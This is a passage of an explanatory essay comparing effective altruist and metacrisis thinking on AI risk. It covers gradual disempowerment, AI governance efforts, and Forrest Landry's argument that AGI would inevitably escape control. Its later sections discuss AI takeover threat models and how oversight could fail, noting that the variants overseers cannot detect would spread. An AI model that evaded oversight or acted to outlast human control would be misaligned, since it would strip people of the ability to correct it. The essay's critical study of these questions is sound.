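People on this side now treat AI risk as more than a technical problem. The philosopher Will MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism, wants the movement to take on the whole transition to a society with artificial general intelligence. His list of neglected problems includes coups by people who control AI, concentration of power, preserving democracy, and whether AI systems deserve moral concern. He suggests that about 15% of effective altruists should work mainly outside the movement's traditional causes for now, rising to 30% or more. He compares the task to a second Enlightenment, with effective altruists helping to design the institutions and culture of the next era.

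MacAskill reaches this conclusion using the same tests that led others to work on alignment. Technical safety now has training fellowships, and some employers pay new researchers around a million dollars a year, including shares. Hardly anyone trains people to prevent an AI-assisted coup, so an extra person may do more good working on coup prevention, even if alignment is just as important. He admits that these newer fields can't yet take in many people, and that his argument looks weak to someone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely.

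Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made a related argument in a talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston. He said the movement's early members succeeded partly through decoupling, which means treating a problem apart from its social setting. Now that they influence governments, he thinks they need to understand politics and history, and to have the kind of character that others trust.

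Ngo claimed that environmentalists worsened climate change by opposing nuclear power, and warned his audience that people who care about AI safety might make a similar mistake. They might speed up the AI race, or centralise power over AI and so make a takeover easier. Ngo told the audience to discount his claims by about 20%, and his history of environmentalism leaves out a good deal. But anyone in the sensemaking scene would be familiar with his main point, that solving one problem without considering the wider context can cause another.

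The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, did some of the first alignment research. Its leaders now think technical work is very unlikely to succeed in time, and they campaign for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. That agreement would leave most of Game A as it is, so they still treat AI as a separate problem.

### Losing influence without a takeover

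The argument closest to the metacrisis one comes from AI researchers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over society without any AI seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues think the economy, culture and the state currently serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also serve people because they can't run without human participation. About 60% of the US economy's output pays for labour, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who may refuse to cooperate.

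AI could remove this dependence. A company that lets AI make decisions may outcompete one that waits for human approval, which then has to do the same or close. As wages shrink, people's purchases have less effect on what the economy produces. Automated police would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that rely on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

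One system, such as the state, can't easily correct another, such as the economy. If the government replaced wages lost to AI with payments, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies that profited from AI could spend the money on lobbying and advertising against any limits. People might stay rich but lose their influence or, worse, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy until they could not afford to live. Owning shares might not protect them for long. England's landed aristocrats held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

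Most of this resembles Schmachtenberger's own argument. Competition drives the process, it spreads between systems, and an AI that does exactly what its owner asks can still contribute to it. Kulveit and colleagues also call for research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning the alignment of a whole civilisation of people and machines. This is close to Schmachtenberger's third attractor, and like him, they have no design for it. They write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

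Schmachtenberger thinks civilisation is already misaligned, whereas they think it works tolerably because it needs people. Their view explains both why the destructive competition Alexander calls Moloch hasn't already overwhelmed human interests and why AI could change that. Alexander had part of the idea when he wrote about firms staffed by robots. But their account covers fewer risks than Schmachtenberger's. It gives no reason to expect an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, and the mechanism it describes would hardly operate if machines could not replace most workers.

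Kulveit and colleagues' argument is also easier to check than the claim that modern culture is too immature for its technology. They suggest tracking labour's and AI's shares of the economy, how many major company decisions AI makes, and how hard laws are for people to understand. If wages held up as AI improved, that would count against their argument.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment in the early stages could lead to strict laws or unrest that stopped companies from building more AI. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that a country that reacted this way would fall behind others, which is why they expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps unless many countries adopt them.

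### What the sensemaking side still objects to

Wilberg finds that AI governance researchers and metacrisis theorists already agree on a good deal. Both consider AI an especially serious risk, expect global dangers to make each other worse, and blame races between companies and states. He thinks AI governance researchers could pay more attention to how a failure in one system spreads to others, and to whether civilisation as a whole is misaligned. He also grants that metacrisis theorists rarely work out what a government or company should do.

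One objection is that a lab that aligns its own AI doesn't stop the race. That's true, but a good technique can change the race by making care less of a disadvantage. In the two-lab game, a technique that raised the payoff for care by more than 1 point would lead both labs to choose care without a treaty. RLHF did something like this. It made models more useful as well as better behaved, and companies widely adopted it. But it also made AI more profitable, which gave them more reason to race. And a technique that made care less of a disadvantage wouldn't be enough if the last and most important precautions were still slow and expensive.

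Another objection is that controls strong enough to prevent a catastrophe could produce a dictatorship. Wilberg thinks AI governance researchers concentrate on coordination failures and should give equal attention to this danger. MacAskill's list of problems is a partial answer. Another partial answer is that large AI systems need enormous data centres, which inspectors can find without searching everyone's home. But this answer weakens as software improves. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a dangerous system tenfold, inspectors would have to look for 10,000 chips instead of 100,000, and eventually for something that fits in a basement.

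This makes Christiano's proposal that labs stop improving their algorithms more important than it might seem. Constantin quotes him as saying "they should stop that right now". According to Patel, his reason is that the labs can't yet protect their models and research secrets. China could steal a superintelligence that was still improving, and an American lab that saw its own models going wrong could then no longer risk slowing down. A pause would also keep dangerous AI in large data centres for longer, so governments could control it with less surveillance.

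The third objection is about progress. Wilberg says AI governance textbooks usually accept that industrial civilisation has, on balance, made life better. Schmachtenberger disputes this in "Development in Progress", a book-length essay. He argues that people live longer but not necessarily better, and that accounts of progress omit environmental damage and the new risks that technology creates. Alignment researchers don't have to settle the question, since someone who regrets the industrial revolution can still want to survive AI. The question matters more when deciding whether to build AI at all. MacAskill and many other effective altruists expect a great deal from further progress, so they think a halt would give up a lot. If Schmachtenberger is right about progress, the halt MIRI proposes would give up little.

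### Can existing institutions slow the race?

Defenders of direct work need governments and companies to restrain the race without a new civilisation. The record for late 2026 is mixed.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The law makes secrecy harder, which matters because treaties and penalties work only if someone can detect violations. But it lets companies set most of their own safety standards, and it doesn't cap what they build. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. A penalty that small wouldn't change the outcome of the two-lab game.

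OpenAI has proposed limits on AI capability itself. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came up with the idea, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, adopted it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The suggested measure is how well a model predicts text.

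No lab has yet accepted a limit under the proposal. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, and they praise competition for preventing a concentration of power. Their plan would therefore slow the race without ending it. A voluntary agreement is more likely to hold if the labs come to doubt that winning the race is worth the danger.

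The United States and China have begun to address the problem that no state law can solve. In September 2026, their presidents agreed to set up a channel for their governments to discuss AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that when the two met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work.

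Neither agreement limits how powerful an AI either country may build. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows how far apart the two leaders' public positions remained that month. Still, rivals often begin by agreeing to talk. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and signed their first agreement limiting long-range nuclear missiles in 1972. A similar nine-year delay would be three times as long as the period in Christiano's warning.

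## People and arguments that have crossed between the two

### Liv Boeree

A few people are active in both communities, and Liv Boeree is the best known of them. She studied astrophysics, then played poker professionally and won a European Poker Tour title and a World Series of Poker bracelet. In Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*, she recalls that Swiss philosophers introduced her and several other players to effective altruism around 2014. That year she co-founded Raising for Effective Giving, which has raised more than $14 million for charities. She thinks poker is good preparation for such work because players must think in probabilities and judge whether they won through skill or luck.

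Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" inspired Liv Boeree to make videos about Moloch, in which she dresses up as the god. She also gave a TED talk on how competition threatens the safe development of AI. Her podcast, Win-Win, began in March 2023 with a conversation with Daniel Schmachtenberger. Later guests included Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and Malo Bourgon of MIRI.

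Boeree likes competition and thinks it drives much of human progress. In Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), she tells the host, Spencer Greenberg, that competition is healthy when the rewards for each player are aligned with what is good for everyone. Social media companies currently make money by keeping people on their phones. They would compete healthily if they made it by educating people and leaving them happier.

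Poor information can turn a healthy contest into an unhealthy one. Boeree imagines an athlete with 30 rivals, each of whom has a 5% chance of doping. The chance that at least one is doping is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. An athlete who would prefer a clean race may therefore assume that someone is already doping and start doping too.

She calls Moloch "arguably" the source of the world's biggest problems, from cattle ranching in the Amazon to pollution, clickbait and the AI race. She has heard people call Moloch a generator function, Schmachtenberger's term. But competition only partly explains some of her examples, since people would still want beef if one company owned every ranch, and a monopoly would still sell oil.

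Boeree sees two ways out of a trap. Someone can change the rules, or the players can see where the game is heading and make a personal sacrifice to stop it. She calls the second approach one of the most promising, though she thinks many traps need both. Her clearest examples of success all come from changing the rules: the Montreal Protocol on CFCs, the treaties that helped cut the world's nuclear weapons from about 60,000 to 13,000, and the Antarctic Treaty. Her examples of the second approach are weaker. She suggests the decline of slavery, but Greenberg points out that in the United States the government forced slaveholders to stop. Another example is her own decision to stop using beauty filters on her photographs, but she gained followers by speaking out against them, so that trap can't have been very strong.

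She is also excited about zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Greenberg mentions a proposal to use related methods in disarmament, so that a country could show inspectors that a warhead is real without revealing its design. This could help rivals who would keep an agreement if they could check on each other without exposing secrets.

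When Boeree asked the Effective Altruism Forum for feedback on her TED talk, an alignment researcher who also works on game theory praised nearly all of it. His one doubt was about her call for leaders willing to stop playing Moloch's game. He wrote that such leaders might lose their jobs, so how much stopping would hurt them matters more than their willingness. The two-lab game supports his point, because a chief executive who cares about the other lab changes nothing if the board replaces her with someone who doesn't.

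Boeree takes the habit of measuring what charity achieves from effective altruism, and she gets from the sensemaking scene the idea that one mechanism lies behind most dangers and that both people and rules must change. She told Greenberg that Game B sounded very cool in principle but that she was no expert, and she could say little about it beyond its interest in technologies for coordination. She loves capitalism and wants companies to pay for the harm they cause, a reform that most economists working within the existing system, Game A, would recognise.

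Boeree also describes a spectrum from "rationality" to "woo", by which she means spirits, energy healing and other things science doesn't recognise. She used to be far towards the rational end. Then, after doctors said a hearing disorder would make her deaf, a woman performed a kind of energy healing on her and told her the symptoms would last another couple of weeks. They stopped within 10 to 16 days. Boeree concedes that this could be coincidence or a placebo effect. She thinks most ideas from the woo end are nonsense but a few are valuable, and that people who never look there will miss them. It is hard to tell which are which, and rationalists had that difficulty with an argument from the Game B circle.

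### Landry's argument

Forrest Landry, the philosopher who worked with Schmachtenberger and Hall, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would certainly end all life on Earth, even if its makers gave it good values. Remmelt Ellen has tried more than ten times to summarise the argument for rationalists and effective altruists. He is a coordinator at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which people try out AI safety research. His main post, *The Control Problem*, compares safe AGI to perpetual motion machines, which engineers also tried to build before anyone knew they were impossible. He and Landry think machines will come to reshape the world to suit their substrate, the material they are made of, and call this process substrate-needs convergence.

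Landry sets out the argument in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, recorded in March 2023. He begins by arguing that to keep an AI safe, people would have to know its inputs, model its workings, predict its outputs, compare them with some standard of safety and block the unsafe ones. He thinks nobody can do any of these completely, and that failing at any one of them is enough for the whole effort to fail.

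He bases his argument about prediction on Rice's theorem, which says that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it has some given property of behaviour. For example, a checker that could always tell whether a program would ever do harm could also tell whether any harmless calculation ever finishes. Someone could add an instruction to do harm at the end of the calculation, and the new program would do harm only if the calculation finished. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every calculation, whether it finishes.

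Rice's theorem is sound, but it covers all possible programs, and engineers need to check only the one they mean to run. They can write that program in a way that makes checking easier. They can also use a checker that rejects everything it can't prove safe, which would reject many harmless programs but never approve a harmful one. Nobody knows how to build a powerful AI that would pass such a check, but the theorem doesn't show that it is impossible.

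Landry then argues from evolution. Machines wear out, so an AI that lasts must get replacement parts, from people at first and later from automated factories. Some designs will happen to affect the world in ways that produce more machines of the same kind, and those designs will spread. The machines don't have to want this, just as the first cells didn't want to reproduce. Rutt gives the example of 10,000 early AGIs in 2050, a few of which tend to expand. If ten of them grew in number by 20% a year and the others stayed constant, the expanding kind would be the majority after 38 years.

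Rutt asks whether people could forbid AIs from modifying themselves or growing without human direction. Landry says this would work for a time, but that machines have too many ways to influence the next generation of machines, and companies and armies gain by leaving those ways open. He argues that each such influence would make the machines slightly better at lasting and spreading, and that these effects would accumulate.

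The last step is that machines and people need different surroundings. Ellen's *The convergent dynamic we missed* gives the example of silicon, which chipmakers melt at over 1,400°C, while the finished chips run best in the cold. People always need roughly room temperature. Landry adds that chip factories already keep people away from much of the process because dust and moisture ruin the chips. He expects machines to displace people much as people have displaced animals, which cannot stop a bulldozer. Ellen reports Landry's estimate that self-sufficient machinery would destroy the world's ecosystems in under 500 years.

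Yudkowsky argues that a capable enough AI would plan to get power and resources, because they help with almost any goal. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. Rutt caricatures the scenario as someone getting the mathematics right at nine in the morning and everyone being dead by the afternoon. Landry's argument does not require machines to plan, and they could be a tenth as intelligent as people. He thinks the change could take two or three generations, too slow for most people to notice. He also accepts Yudkowsky's argument, so he considers himself the more pessimistic of the two. If he is right, solving alignment would only postpone extinction.

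His short-term advice is not to build AGI, which is close to the halt that MIRI wants. His long-term advice, which is pure Game B, is that communities should find ways to make decisions that don't depend on money, and should separate business from government as many countries separate church from state.

Part of Landry's argument resembles the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues described two years later. They present it only as a risk, while Landry says that extinction is inevitable once AGI exists. Most objections to his argument are to this claim of inevitability.

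### Inevitable or only plausible?

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which Will Petillo wrote with Ellen's help, gives the clearest version of the argument. Petillo divides it into nine steps and claims only that it is plausible. The fifth step is that, to protect its values from evolution, an AI would need more control than any system can have. Several readers called this the crux, and Ellen agreed. Petillo says proving it is beyond the scope of his post.

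Landry has to show that the machines will always spread faster than people, or other machines, can correct them. Showing that control is imperfect isn't enough. If overseers shut down a fifth of the expanding AIs each year and the rest multiplied by 20%, their number would fall by 4% a year (0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96), even though the overseers missed most of them in any one year.

Ellen makes the good point in reply that overseers remove the variants they can detect, so the ones they can't detect spread, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria behind. The share that overseers catch would then fall over time. But overseers can also improve their methods, and Ellen doesn't establish whether they would keep up. One critic proposed that many copies of an AI could constantly compare their software and switch off any copy that had changed. Ellen accepts that such methods work for single bits of data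 but doubts they work for a whole automated economy, where nobody can define every error in advance.

Another critic, commenting on *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, asked why failures should build up. Semiconductor factories are highly automated, and their failures don't build up until they kill everyone inside, because people and machines notice errors and correct them. Ellen answered that these factories depend on people. If they poisoned too many workers, the others would leave, and the factories would also lose the suppliers, builders and power stations they rely on. Ellen argued that an AGI that could maintain itself would not have that restraint, leaving only deliberate safeguards.

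This is a good answer to the factory example because it explains why the safety record of today's machines, though good, is little evidence of how safe machines that don't need us would be, but it doesn't show that deliberate safeguards must fail.

A defender of the argument tried to show this with Boeing. One of its aircraft lost a door panel in flight, even though two earlier crashes had led to closer oversight. Small lapses had combined in a way that no one was checking for. But nobody died, and regulators grounded similar planes until engineers had inspected them. Aviation is safe largely because people can learn from one accident before the next. The defender's better point is that people may not be able to do this with an AI that keeps learning and changing, since each lesson would apply to a system that no longer exists.

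Other critics argued that an AI that shared human values and understood Landry's argument could rebuild itself from different materials or move its factories to uninhabited planets. If nothing else worked, it could shut itself down to avoid harming people. Ellen and other defenders reply that this assumes the AI would stay aligned, which they deny is possible.

That reply would be fair if the critics were claiming that such an escape is likely. But Landry says extinction is certain, so a single escape that might work is enough to refute him, and the defenders haven't ruled out every such escape. This objection doesn't refute Petillo's more modest claim, which gives alignment researchers, who mostly study whether an AI is safe to begin with, a reason to ask whether a safe AI would remain safe after centuries of repairs and upgrades.

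### Who has to do the work?

Many readers never reached these questions. A critic commenting on the Stop AI post says Paul Christiano read some of the material and concluded that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery". The critic agreed, citing as warning signs that Landry and Ellen seemed to claim a proof that safe AI is impossible, that they invoked famous theorems, and that one essay was laid out like a poem. Fully understanding the argument apparently required reading *An Immanent Metaphysics*, Landry's 517-page book.

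Ellen replied that he had never claimed a mathematical proof. He said that Landry had reasoned in a formal notation of his own, and that they now said "formal reasoning" because "proof" misled people. The short lines, he said, were meant to make each claim easier to examine. He said Christiano had misread one statement of the conclusion and then dismissed the whole project. He also pointed out that Anders Sandberg, a researcher well known to effective altruists, was working with Landry on a mathematical model of the problem, and asked why Sandberg would work with a crank.

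The new wording addresses the complaint about the word but doesn't fix the underlying problem. Strangers can check a mathematical proof line by line because every term has a fixed meaning. Landry's argument depends on whether there is "enough" control, and nobody has defined how much that is. Ellen says that readers who can't find a flaw should accept the conclusion, but with an argument this loose, failing to find one may only mean that the reader couldn't tell what to check. Sandberg's involvement is a reason to take a closer look, and the critic did say he didn't expect a joint paper to be crankery. He expected it to prove something true, but from assumptions too strong for us to learn much about real AI.

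When a reader of Petillo's post asked for a link to the proof of the fifth step, Ellen warned that his answer would sound unsatisfying. He said that understanding the argument takes patience, and that conversations usually fail unless the other person puts in at least a fifth of the time he spends explaining it. That is a lot to ask, because someone who spent a week on every strange manuscript with a one-in-twenty chance of being right would need twenty weeks, on average, to find a correct one.

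Still, the rationalists' shortcuts have drawbacks too. The critic admitted that superficial signs couldn't show an argument to be worthless, and his question about factories was much more useful than his remarks about style. Ellen answered it at length and later noted that no one had replied. He doesn't object when readers say they have no time and are relying on first impressions for now, but he does object when they present those impressions as a verdict. Petillo's experience supports him, since Petillo found that the main claim was not what he had first thought and became less sceptical as he understood it better.

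Ellen has also lost allies by overclaiming. Another commenter, who admired the protest, begged him not to tie Stop AI to the claim that extinction is more than 99% likely, because people who agreed with nearly everything else the group stood for would have to begin by saying they disagreed with that claim.

In 2021 Chris Leong urged rationalists to engage with the sensemaking scene. He later came to doubt that its members can tell their good ideas from their bad ones. Both views could be right, but then outsiders would have to pick out the good ideas themselves.

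Greenberg told Boeree on Clearer Thinking that his team had measured how strongly people resist bad ideas and how eagerly they look for unfamiliar ones. He had expected people who were high on one to be low on the other, but the two were uncorrelated, so a community could be good at both.

Landry's reception in his own circle gives Leong's doubt some support. Rutt likes to say that he reaches for his pistol when someone mentions metaphysics, and on The Jim Rutt Show he pressed Landry hard on why a machine with no desires would try to preserve itself. But he accepted without argument Landry's claim that Rice's theorem rules out any engineering solution.
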